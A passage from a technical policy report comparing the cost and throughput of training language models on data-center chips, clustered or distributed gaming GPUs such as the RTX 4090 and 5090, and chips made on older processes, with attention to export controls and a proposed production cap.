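| | Share of B300 cluster's cost | B30A cost relative to B300 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 78% |
| Networking | 19% | 2.0 | 38% |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 124% |

Servers cost more because matching one eight-chip B300 server takes two B30A servers, each with its own processors, memory and casing. Based on the prices of earlier chips, IFP estimates that a B30A server would cost 55% as much as a B300 server, so two would cost 10% more than one B300 server. Energy costs fall because a B30A server should draw less than half the power of a B300 server. Networking costs double because there are twice as many chips to connect, and this adds 19 of the 24 percentage points.

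That doubling assumes that every B30A gets as much network bandwidth as a B300, although it has half the computing power. If two B30As shared one connection, as eight A100s do in Fire-Flyer 2, their cluster would have the same bandwidth per unit of compute as the B300 cluster. Networking would then cost about the same for both clusters, and the gap would shrink from 24% to about 5%.

IFP's assumption that both clusters reach the same utilization could make the estimate too low. An eight-chip B30A server has half as much compute connected by NVLink as an eight-chip B300 server, which would probably slow the training of large mixture-of-experts models. Racks with 72 B30As would avoid most of that slowdown.

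## Training on a single server of RTX 4090 gaming cards

At list price, an RTX 4090 offers about 2.5 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100, but it has little memory and slow links to other cards. Software can work around both limits within a single server, and several teams have measured how much these workarounds slow training.

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) compare the two chips in *LLMQ*, which describes a program for training on consumer cards:

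| | H100 | RTX 4090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak rate | 989 TFLOP/s | 165 TFLOP/s | 6 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 3.3 |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 14 |
| Price | $30,000 | $2,000 | 15 |

One H100 costs as much as 15 RTX 4090s, which together have 2.5 times its speed and 4.5 times its memory. But that memory is split into 24 GB per card, and the connections between the cards are slow.

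The RTX 4090's peak speed for training is normally about 165 TFLOP/s, half the 330 TFLOP/s that some sources list. The higher figure, which would make the card faster than an A100, applies only when it keeps running totals in 16 bits. Training normally keeps them in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and Nvidia's gaming cards then run at half speed. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes the same restriction for the RTX 5090.

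### What has to fit in memory

A training run stores much more than the model's weights (its parameters). Adam, the usual method for updating them, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, put the total at 16 bytes per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 GB:

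| What the run stores | Bytes per parameter | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, for the arithmetic | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights, for small updates | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card has room for 1.5 billion parameters. The A100 and H100 described in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) each have 80 GB, enough for 5 billion, so a 7B model does not fit on one of them either. But eight of these chips have 640 GB in total, compared with 192 GB for eight RTX 4090s.

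The chip's memory must also hold activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. These grow with the amount of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single text of 16,000 tokens produces 68 GB of activations, almost three times the memory of an RTX 4090.

### Ways to save memory, and what they cost in speed

**Recomputation.** A program can store only the input to each layer and recompute the other activations during the backward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer's input is 4,096 numbers per token, so the 68 GB shrinks to about 4 GB, plus 2 GB for the layer in progress. This requires a second forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic. Utilization excludes that extra work, so a card that was busy all the time would show only 75%. On an RTX 4090, recomputing a layer is 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as loading its saved activations from the host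 computer's memory (Luo et al.).

The cards can shard the weights, gradients and Adam's averages, so that each card stores only part of them. Each card then has to collect the missing weights of every layer from the others before it can compute that layer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the slowdown in *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, using eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower NVLink for the Chinese market. Sharding everything in Llama 2 7B cut memory use from 67 to 31 GB per chip and made training 27% slower. The slowdown is much greater over PCIe. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a gaming server using this method spent about 70% of its time on communication.

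The program can offload most of the data to host memory and load one layer at a time onto the card. In the 2023 tests, offloading only Adam's running averages made training on the A800s 15 times slower with the smallest batches of text and four times slower with the largest.

Much of that loss is avoidable, because the time needed to load a layer depends on the layer's size, not on the amount of text. PCIe delivers about 32 GB a second to an RTX 4090. In the time it takes to load one 16-bit weight, the card can do about 10,300 operations. A forward pass needs two operations per weight for each token. So if the card processes more than about 5,200 tokens each time it loads a layer, the arithmetic takes longer than the transfer, and a program can load the next layer while the card computes. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the threshold is about three texts at a time. When Luo and colleagues trained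 Llama 3.1 8B on one card, speed stopped rising at about the same point. Mixture-of-experts models can need closer to 100 texts, because the card must load every expert even though each token uses only a few.

**Lower precision.** LLMQ stores Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves their size. It also does most of the multiplication in FP8, which made a 7B model train 59% faster on one RTX 4090. FP8 saves little memory in LLMQ because converting between formats needs extra working memory.

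Training with fewer bits can reduce a model's quality. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 1.5B model on 10 billion tokens and found that FP8 closely tracked BF16. But they warn that low-precision training that works in short runs often fails in longer ones.

**Updating part of the model at a time.** *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model into three parts and trains one part at a time. Only that part needs gradients and Adam's averages, so peak memory falls by more than 45%. In the paper's tests with Adam, the method needed 1.39 times as many passes through the data on average, and 2.89 times in the worst case.

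Even with ordinary training, their 7B model cost $3.37 on eight RTX 4090s and $43.74 on two A100s. That comparison overstates the gaming cards' advantage, because the team trained in 32-bit arithmetic, in which an RTX 4090's peak speed is four times an A100's. Developers of large models use 16 bits or fewer, at which the A100 is faster.

### Four RTX 4090s in a workstation

LLMQ combines recomputation, sharding, offloading and lower precision, using only as much of each as the card requires. It can train a 7B model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper gaming card with 16 GB, by keeping two layers on the card, one in use and one in transit. The host computer holds the other 54 GB. The 5060 Ti reaches 70% utilization, compared with 61% for an RTX 4090 on the same model. It does only about a third as much arithmetic per second but has the same PCIe bandwidth, so it spends less time waiting for data.

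Schultheis and Alistarh also tested four RTX 4090s against four of Nvidia's L40S, a professional card of the same generation. The table gives their FP8 training results. They compare each operation's speed with the peak rate for its own number format.

| Model | RTX 4090s: tokens/s | Utilization | L40S cards: tokens/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16,500 | 58% | 21,000 | 34% |
| 14B | 7,800 | 54% | 10,000 | 31% |
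| 32B | 3,400 | 51% | 4,200 | 29% |

The professional L40S cards were about a quarter faster, despite their low utilization. Some of the utilization gap arises because the cards' rated peaks differ from the speeds they can reach. On one large matrix multiplication, an L40S reached only three-quarters of its rated peak, apparently because of heat or power limits, while an RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its own. An L40S is therefore worth choosing for this work only if it costs less than about 1.25 times as much per hour as an RTX 4090.

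The gaming cards did this well only because LLMQ changes how they exchange data. Recent gaming cards cannot send data directly to each other over PCIe, so everything passes through host memory. After each update, every card writes its share of the weights to host memory once, and the other cards read it as often as needed. LLMQ also moves data with the cards' copying units, much as DeepSeek's HFReduce did on A100s, which leaves the arithmetic units free. The four RTX 4090s trained the 14B model at 7,800 tokens a second with LLMQ's method and 4,300 with NCCL. Switching from NCCL to LLMQ's method sped up the L40S cards by only 4%.

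Software that developers already use may be much slower. LLaMA-Factory, a popular training tool, trained the 14B model half as fast as LLMQ in BF16 and ran out of memory on the 32B model.

At 7,800 tokens a second and six operations per parameter per token, each RTX 4090 does about 164 TFLOP/s of useful work. *Asuka-FM* (González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of 33 cents an hour for October 2026, which works out to 56 cents per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP. The same amount of compute costs about $1.00 on an H100, at November's short-term price of $2.95 an hour and the speed the chip reaches in Nvidia's FP8 test with Llama 3.1 405B. The RTX 4090 is therefore cheaper to rent for a job that fits in one workstation. But the H100 result is for a model more than ten times as large as any that the workstation trained.

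### Eight RTX 4090s against eight A800s

In 2023, gaming servers were hopeless for this work. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with one text per batch, eight A800s were about 50 times as fast as eight RTX 4090s. Their texts were only 350 tokens long, so each card had far too little arithmetic to do while it waited for the next layer. With the largest batches that fit in memory, the A800s were still eight times as fast as the RTX 4090s and 19 times as fast as eight RTX 3090s. On the 13B model they outran the RTX 4090s by a factor of 86. (These comparisons exclude runs with 4-bit weights, which were much faster on the gaming cards but risked a failure to learn.)

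By 2026, Luo and colleagues could train models on eight RTX 4090s at at least 76% of the speed that the best earlier software reached on eight A800s. They tested five models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The cards were the same as in 2023, so the improvement came from software, though the models and text lengths also differed.

The biggest change was to stop sending weights between cards. Sharding sends every layer's weights to every card. A 2023 system called Mobius instead used pipeline parallelism. It loaded each card's layers from host memory and sent only the much smaller results between cards. Pipelines also waste time, because every card waits for the slowest one. In a language model, that is usually the card with the final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. Cards could be idle up to 30% of the time.

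Luo and colleagues' RoundPipe system removes most of this waiting. Because the weights sit in host memory, no layer has to belong to a particular card, so RoundPipe gives each successive group of layers to the next card in turn. With recomputation included, a layer's backward pass takes about three times as long as its forward pass, so RoundPipe typically groups three layers together in the forward pass but handles them one at a time in the backward pass. In a simulation based on measured layer times, the cards were idle less than 4.5% of the time.

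RoundPipe also runs the weight updates on the server's CPUs while the cards begin the next step. An update can take almost ten seconds for a 32B model, so the overlap saves a lot of time, but it means the cards work with weights that are one update old. Earlier research found that using these older weights did not harm learning. RoundPipe trains 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best earlier system on RTX 4090s, or 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast if the cards wait for each update.

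The eight-card RTX 4090 server in these tests cost $2.32 an hour, and the eight-chip A800 server cost $8.16. Luo and colleagues find that the gaming server cost less per billion tokens for every model. How much less depends on what software the A800s run, because RoundPipe also speeds them up, by up to 1.47 times. The limits in the table follow from the reported speeds and prices.

| Software on the A800s | Gaming server's relative speed | Its tokens per dollar, relative to the A800s | A800 price per chip-hour at which the two break even |
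|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | at least 76% | at least 2.7 times | at most 38 cents |
| RoundPipe | at least 52% | at least 1.8 times | at most 56 cents |

The second row is the fairer comparison. An RTX 4090 has only about half the peak rate of an A800, so if it reaches 76% of the A800's speed, the software running on the A800 is probably leaving much of that chip's capacity unused.

Rental prices also vary. Liu and colleagues paid 29 cents an hour for an RTX 4090, the same as in the RoundPipe tests, but 69 cents for an A800 instead of $1.02. At those prices, the gaming server's lead over A800s running RoundPipe could be as small as 1.2 times. The cheapest A100s on Vast.ai rented for 27 cents an hour in early November 2026, which would probably have made them a better deal than the gaming server. A week later they cost 53 cents, and the gaming server would have been about as cheap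 or cheaper.

### When the model is too large for the card

*$100K or 100 Days*, by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), looks at the cost of buying hardware instead of renting it. The Brown University team estimated how long various machines would take to train Pythia models, using the fastest combination of standard memory-saving methods. The table uses their estimates and prices to compare four eight-chip servers. Each server's price is spread evenly over five years, and the cost of a training run is the resulting daily cost multiplied by the number of days the run takes.

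| Server | Price | 410M model | 1B model | 2.8B model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 RTX 3090 | $20,900 | $220 | $340 | $2,000 | $14,300 |
| 8 A6000 | $48,900 | $400 | $590 | $2,400 | $7,100 |
| 8 A100 | $162,500 | $530 | $800 | $3,100 | $6,900 |
| 8 H100 | $250,500 | $410 | $550 | $2,100 | $4,400 |

The gaming server is cheapest for the two smaller models and costs about the same as the H100s for the 2.8B model. For the 6.9B model, it costs more than three times as much as the H100s and would take 1,250 days, compared with 77 on the A100s. The A100's peak rate is only 4.4 times the RTX 3090's, so most of that 16-fold difference comes from the RTX 3090s' limited memory and slow links. The table leaves out electricity, which would add the most to the cost of the slowest server. At the power price used earlier, including it would remove about two-thirds of the RTX 3090s' cost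 advantage over the H100s on the 1B model.

Better software would probably move the crossover to larger models. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training a 14B model on a single RTX 3090 at 30 TFLOP/s, about 43% of the card's peak, by streaming the model from host memory. The choice of memory-saving methods also matters. For the Pythia models, the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one.

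Extra memory doesn't help if the model already fits. González and colleagues trained a 206-million-parameter image generator, which used only about 15 GB on an RTX 4090, on that card and on an A40, a data-center card from the A100's generation. The A40 has 48 GB of memory and roughly the same rated speed, but a training step took 608 milliseconds on it and 308 on the RTX 4090. The team attributes the difference to the RTX 4090's faster memory and to its cache, a small store on the chip, which is 12 times as large as the A40's. At 33 cents an hour for the RTX 4090 and 40 cents for the A40, each step cost less than half as much on the gaming card.

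This team also completed a real training run. It took 149 hours on one RTX 4090 and cost $49, or 87 cents per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP in BF16.

### The limits of one server

A single gaming server is too slow to train any but small models. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter. At the speeds LLMQ reached on four RTX 4090s, training on that many tokens would take almost 14 months for a 14B model and six years for a 32B one. Eight cards might halve those times.

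Offloading also moves the memory demand from the GPUs to the host computer. RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, or 650 GB for a 32B model. The test server had 800 GB, enough to train about 40 billion parameters. Memory prices have jumped in 2026, so such a server may now cost more than the $2.32 an hour in the comparison. The server could train the 235B model only with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA is useful for adapting a finished model but does not create a new one.

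Text length has a separate limit, because the card still has to hold the activations of the layers it is working on. On RTX 4090s, RoundPipe could handle texts of up to 49,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and 28,000 with a 32B model. Adding cards did not raise either limit. On A800s, it reached at least 192,000 tokens with models of up to 20 billion parameters.

All of these results except the image model's come from short tests. Luo and colleagues averaged ten training steps, and Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated months of training from a few steps. Neither measurement includes the failures and restarts that reduce uptime in a long training run.

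None of the server comparisons involved a network either. The gradients of a 32B model take up 64 GB per step at 2 bytes each. On one server, they only have to move as far as host memory, but several servers training the same model would have to combine them over much slower links.

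## Clusters of gaming cards, from 24 RTX 5090s to thousands

To train faster than a single gaming server can, a developer has to connect several. *Puro-2B*, an August 2026 report from Tsinghua University, describes the best-documented attempt. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on 1.4 trillion tokens using only RTX 5090s, and put the cost at $6,891.

The training had two phases, the second on four times as many cards:

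| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Training time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Cost at $0.31 per card-hour | $1,840 | $5,050 |
| Useful speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |
| Utilization | 73% | 59% |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP | $0.36 | $0.44 |

The utilization figures use a blended peak of 327 TFLOP/s, because 72% of the arithmetic ran in FP8 and the rest in BF16. Utilization was 57% and then 46% when measured against the FP8 peak alone, as in Nvidia's benchmarks of the H100 and Blackwell.

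The finished model scores somewhat above Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and a little below Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team estimates that reproducing Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost $217,000 on rented H100s, about 31 times as much as Puro-2B. Qwen2.5-1.5B took about ten times as much compute, so the cards, their price and the use of FP8 account for the remaining factor of roughly three.

### What 31 cents an hour covers

The team chose the RTX 5090 after comparing four chips:

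| Chip | Peak BF16 rate | Memory | Price per hour | Peak BF16 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | $1.79 | 0.63 × 10¹⁸ |
| H200 | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 141 GB | $4.00 | 0.89 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 TFLOP/s | 96 GB | $1.89 | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 TFLOP/s | 32 GB | $0.31 | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ |

On these figures, the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times the H200's peak compute per dollar, but its price was calculated differently. The first three prices are rents from a public platform on 16 August 2026. The RTX 5090 has no comparable public rental market, because Nvidia's license terms restrict it, so the team spread its own hardware and electricity costs over five years. Comparing ownership costs removes the advantage. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a very large cloud company $1.17 an hour, which works out to about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ peak FLOP per dollar.

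The team's comparison is still the right one for a small lab that can't buy data-center chips at a large company's prices. Some private providers confirmed that they rent out RTX 5090s for about the same 31 cents. Their customers choose between that price and the market rent of an H200, which had reached $6.88 by November. At that rent, the gaming card's advantage would rise to 4.7 times.

The 31 cents seems high enough to cover the hardware. It corresponds to $1,763 a month for an eight-card server, or about $106,000 over five years. At the power price used earlier, electricity for the cards would take about $19,000 of that, leaving nearly $11,000 for each card and its share of the server. But the rate seems to leave out the cost of capital. Spreading the hardware cost evenly over five years implies a recovery factor of 0.20 a year. Using Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 instead would raise the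 rate to about 36 cents.

*Puro-2B* also excludes networking and storage from the cost. Networking would probably add little. If eight cards share a connection that costs $4,390, as DeepSeek estimated for its H800 cluster, networking adds about 1.5 cents per card-hour.

Experiments and failed runs matter more. The team ran the second phase at five different lengths to see how quality grows with spending, then once more at full length with the data in a different order. At the same hourly rate, those six runs and the shared first phase cost about $16,700, more than twice the headline figure, excluding any small-scale tests, failed runs or data preparation. The card-hour count also includes only active training, so the cost assumes perfect uptime.

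### Why 96 cards were slower than 24

Each card ran 19% slower in the 96-card cluster than in the 24-card cluster. Both clusters processed 6.3 million tokens per training step. At the reported speeds, a step took about 12.9 seconds on 24 cards and about 4.0 seconds on 96. It would have taken 3.2 seconds on 96 cards if each had kept its speed.

*Puro-2B* attributes the loss mainly to gradient exchange, which takes up a larger share of a shorter step. A rough calculation supports this. At 4 bytes each, the gradients of 2 billion parameters total 8 GB, and sending the updated weights back in 16 bits adds another 4 GB. In a test on 24 cards in three servers, the team measured about 20 GB a second for this kind of exchange. At that speed, exchanging the 12 GB takes around 0.6 seconds, which is about 5% of a 12.9-second step and 15% of a 4.0-second step.

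Memory causes much of the remaining loss. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB, which is all the memory an RTX 5090 has. The team therefore split the model into two pipeline stages in phase 1. In phase 2 it used four, which reduced the gradients each card had to exchange but made the pipeline slower to fill. Each copy of the model also received half as much text per step. By the usual formula, the share of time cards spend waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty rises from about 1.5% to 9%. Adding the gradient exchange gives a predicted step of 3.9 seconds, close to the actual 4.0.

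A data-center chip would lose less because its links are faster. The RTX 5090, like the RTX 4090, connects to other cards in its server only through PCIe, and each server of eight cards shares one 400-gigabit network connection, or about 6 GB a second per card. The team roughly doubled the speed of exchanges between servers by getting around Nvidia's software limits on direct transfers, using changes that Nvidia does not support. The same recipe runs without the changes, but the exchange would take about 1.3 seconds, and the speed on 96 cards would probably drop from 192 to around 160 TFLOP/s.

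### What a frontier-size model would do to the speed

Training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 24,000 RTX 5090s could do that in 90 days if each sustained 192 TFLOP/s. At 31 cents per card per hour, the run would cost about $16 million, roughly what it would cost an owner of H100s running at Nvidia's benchmark speeds.

The cards would not sustain 192 TFLOP/s on a model of that size. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with about 3.2 billion parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, a single layer needs 51 GB, which is more than one card can hold. If the developer split Adam's running averages across the copies of the model, each card would have room for one layer's weights and gradients.

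That layout needs a pipeline of 126 stages, so the 24,000 cards would hold about 190 copies of the model. If each step processes 16 million tokens (2.5 times as many as in Puro-2B's training) in texts of 4,096 tokens, each copy gets about 20 texts per step. A pipeline with p stages and m texts is idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time, or 86% here.

The alternative is tensor parallelism, in which the eight cards in a server share each layer. The pipeline then needs only 16 stages, and its idle time falls to about 42%. But the cards have to combine their results four times per layer for every text, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each exchange involves 134 MB. At the 27 GB a second that the Tsinghua team measured within a server, four exchanges take 34 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 51. Communication would use 40% of the working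 time, unless the software could run some of it during the arithmetic.

| | One layer per card | Eight cards share each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stages | 126 | 16 |
| Time lost to filling and emptying the pipeline | 86% | 42% |
| Working time lost to exchanges within layers | none | 40% |
| Speed per card, before gradient exchange | 26 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |

At 67 TFLOP/s, the run would take more than eight months instead of 90 days, and 10¹⁸ effective FLOP would cost about $1.27. These figures exclude the time needed to send gradients. A step would last about 24 seconds, and each server would have to send around 100 GB of gradients and updated weights per step, which would take two seconds at the network's rated speed or five at the speed the team measured.

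These are estimates for simple layouts, and a good engineering team could improve on them. Larger batches would keep the pipeline fuller, though beyond some batch size each additional token improves the model less. The larger matrices of a 405B model would also use each card's arithmetic units more efficiently. Keeping the whole model in host memory, as RoundPipe does on a single server, would require about 8 TB per server.

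A large mixture-of-experts model would need less arithmetic but more network traffic. DeepSeek's rule for its V4 model, 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOP/s, implies that a card running at 192 TFLOP/s needs 31 GB/s, but the card's share of the Tsinghua network is about 6 GB/s.

*Puro-2B* makes no claim about larger models. The team notes that a bigger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory, and that the RTX 5090's memory could become the bottleneck.

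### A forecast for a stockpile of gaming cards

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied gaming cards on a much larger scale because US export controls largely exempt them. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* asks what Chinese buyers could achieve by collecting as many high-end cards as possible up to 2035. It was written before GPT-5 came out and simulates three scenarios:

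- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls.
- In the second, they invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the US would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
- In the third, better enforcement limits legal imports and pushes some of the buying into illegal trade.

IAPS concludes that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. It estimates that gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center chips. For training large models, it expects data-center chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It bases these speed estimates on published research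 and interviews with experts in distributed computing.

Later price comparisons fall just below the three-to-six range. At list prices, the RTX 4090 offers 2.7 times the H100's BF16 speed per dollar, and the Tsinghua team found the same advantage for the RTX 5090 over the H200. The upper end of the range would fit a calculation based on the RTX 4090's higher listed peak speed, which normal training can't use.

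IAPS's speed forecast was much too favorable to gaming cards. Even in phase 2 of Puro-2B's training, with a model that suits the hardware, an RTX 5090 sustained 192 TFLOP/s. In Nvidia's FP8 benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, an H100 sustains 822 TFLOP/s, more than four times as much, and a GB200 sustains 2,129, about 11 times as much, although both were training a model 200 times larger. The gap that IAPS expected for 2035 therefore opened about a decade early. IAPS was right that the gap would grow, noting that data-center chips were improving faster and that manufacturers had reasons to widen the difference.

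IAPS also expected that substantial engineering work could overcome the practical problems with drivers, card dimensions and support, leaving only "somewhat inferior throughput". Puro-2B supports this for a small model on 96 cards. Nobody has published a comparable result for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on gaming cards, and the estimates above suggest a much larger loss of throughput at that size.

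These errors matter less to IAPS's main conclusion because the stockpile is so large. IAPS expects the cards to be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute it anticipated for GPT-5. If 24,000 cards could do 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in eight or nine months, several hundred thousand could lose much more efficiency and still train a model of that size, though it would be expensive.

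IAPS estimates that the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. It sees little reason to use gaming cards for long if those chips and their software become good enough.

### Training over the internet

The gaming cards used in a training run do not all have to be in one building. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, with help from volunteers' machines. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. Anyone could apply to join with an approved card, at least 24 GB of card memory and a 200-megabit connection. Volunteers supplied 330 machines in total, with about 60 taking part at a time, and Pluralis ran another 44. Of the volunteers' machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s and the rest had professional cards.

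A 200-megabit connection is 2,000 times slower than the link to each Tsinghua server. Sending the parameters of a single layer over it could take about a minute, which rules out ordinary data parallelism. Pluralis's system, Agora, reduces the traffic in two ways. It divides the model into seven pipeline stages and restricts what passes between them to a small set of numbers, which cuts that traffic about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage each update their own copy instead of exchanging gradients, and every 20 steps the copies average a random 5% of their weights in the background.

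The system also has to keep training when machines drop out. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Separate processes route each piece of text through whichever machines are available, give faster ones more work and skip any that have failed. Training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run.

Avraham and colleagues report about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations the pooled hardware could theoretically do. They put this at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 baseline. Actual utilization was about 22%, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The pooled total works out to around 385 TFLOP/s per machine, which suggests that they rated gaming cards at the higher of their peak rates. Utilization would be higher if measured against the lower rate, as is usual.

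Useful speed per machine, which avoids that problem, was about 84 TFLOP/s. If the machines had cost 31 cents an hour each, 10¹⁸ effective FLOP would have cost about $1.01, more than twice the cost on the 96 cards at Tsinghua. The professional cards would have cost more than that.

The largest internet run reached a much higher percentage, 94.5% "compute utilization", but this measures the share of time not spent on communication. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time. Each participant trained a complete copy of the model for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging a heavily compressed summary of how its weights had changed. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of a 10-billion-parameter model, reached 82.1% on the same measure.

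Ordinary utilization, estimated from the report's batch sizes, was about 22% of peak. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per 20-minute period, which works out to around 500 TFLOP/s per chip, including communication time.

| Run | Chips | Connection per participant or server | Useful speed per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, phase 1 | 24 RTX 5090s | 400 gigabits/s | 238 TFLOP/s | 73% |
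| Puro-2B, phase 2 | 96 RTX 5090s | 400 gigabits/s | 192 TFLOP/s | 59% |
| Pluralis-8B | about 105, mostly gaming cards | at least 0.2 gigabits/s | about 84 TFLOP/s | about 22% |
| Covenant-72B | up to about 160 B200s | 0.5 gigabits/s down, 0.11 up | about 500 TFLOP/s | about 22% |

Covenant-72B is weak evidence for training on gaming cards, because each participant needed at least eight B200s. The method requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 1,150 GB, but eight RTX 5090s have only 256 GB in total. Gaming servers would have to use host memory or split the model across the internet, as Pluralis did.

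Infrequent communication can also harm learning. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on slow connections. In synchronous training, where the chips exchanged data at every step, they spent only 1% of their time computing. A method called DiLoCo, which here exchanged data once every 100 steps, raised that share to 36% at 100 megabits a second and 53% at 200. But after 10 billion tokens, the model's perplexity was 18.65 with DiLoCo and 17.53 with synchronous training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Utilization figures don't include the extra training a developer would need to make up the difference.

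Larger models need faster connections even with these methods. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that participants needed roughly 10 to 20 gigabits a second to keep their chips busy over 80% of the time. Each simulated participant had eight chips that together sustained 14,400 TFLOP/s. Eight RTX 5090s at 192 TFLOP/s each would be about nine times slower, so they would exchange data less often and need only about a ninth of the bandwidth. The cards' small memory is still a problem.

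None of these runs comes close to frontier scale. Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B, and Covenant-72B took about 1/75 of Llama's compute. The runs matter more for how a cap treats gaming cards, because an exemption that relies on keeping the cards out of large data centers would not prevent training across many small sites, although the cost per effective FLOP would be high.

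### Prices, supply and licenses

The price of gaming cards depends partly on memory, which became much more expensive in 2026. An RTX 5090 has nearly twice as much memory per unit of peak speed as an H100, though of a cheaper type. Over a five-year life, each extra $1,000 in a card's price adds 2.3 cents an hour, or about 7% of the Tsinghua rate. Even if the whole server cost 50% more, an RTX 5090 would still offer about twice the H200's peak compute per dollar at August's rents.

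A shortage of data-center chips can also raise demand for gaming cards, as it did in China in June, when buyers began repurposing them. Chinese workshops had already been refitting cards with more memory and coolers better suited to dense servers. A 48 GB version eases the memory problem but still has no NVLink. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, written before the 2026 shortage, cites reports that data centers were selling these modified cards for roughly $2,700 to $5,500 each. The owners reportedly preferred a quick sale to waiting three to five years to recover their investment from rent, which suggests that demand for rented gaming cards was weak at the time.

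Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software prohibits many data-center uses, and IAPS adds that owners who use the cards this way have limited access to warranty and technical support. These terms probably deter large companies more than the hardware does, and the license limits may explain why data centers did not fill up with gaming cards despite their attractive list prices. A cloud company that relies on Nvidia for its best chips has little reason to risk that relationship for cheaper compute, while a small lab or a buyer beyond the reach of Nvidia's contracts would risk less by using the cards.

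A production cap that exempted gaming cards could weaken those limits. IAPS points out that manufacturers normally want gaming cards to be poor at large AI workloads so that companies buy the more expensive chips, but that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards were their only way to sell into the Chinese AI market. The incentive would reverse in the same way under the cap. Nvidia could not sell more data-center chips, so it would gain by giving gaming cards more memory and faster links, and by relaxing the license. The drafters would then need a technical definition of an exempt card, and IAPS knows of none that chip designers could not get around.

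## New AI chips made on older manufacturing processes

Even if a cap stopped factories from making more leading-edge AI chips, older factories could still make new AI chips. Such a chip would be slower than a Blackwell chip, but its designers could give it the large memory and fast links that gaming cards lack. Its cost per useful operation depends on how much the older process reduces its performance.

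### What a newer process changes

A process node is a generation of chip-manufacturing technology. Names such as 12 nm and 5 nm once described the size of a transistor's features, but now they mainly show the order of the generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Factories make chips on silicon disks called wafers and charge by the wafer. A newer node fits more transistors on each wafer, so each transistor gets cheaper as long as density rises faster than the wafer's price.

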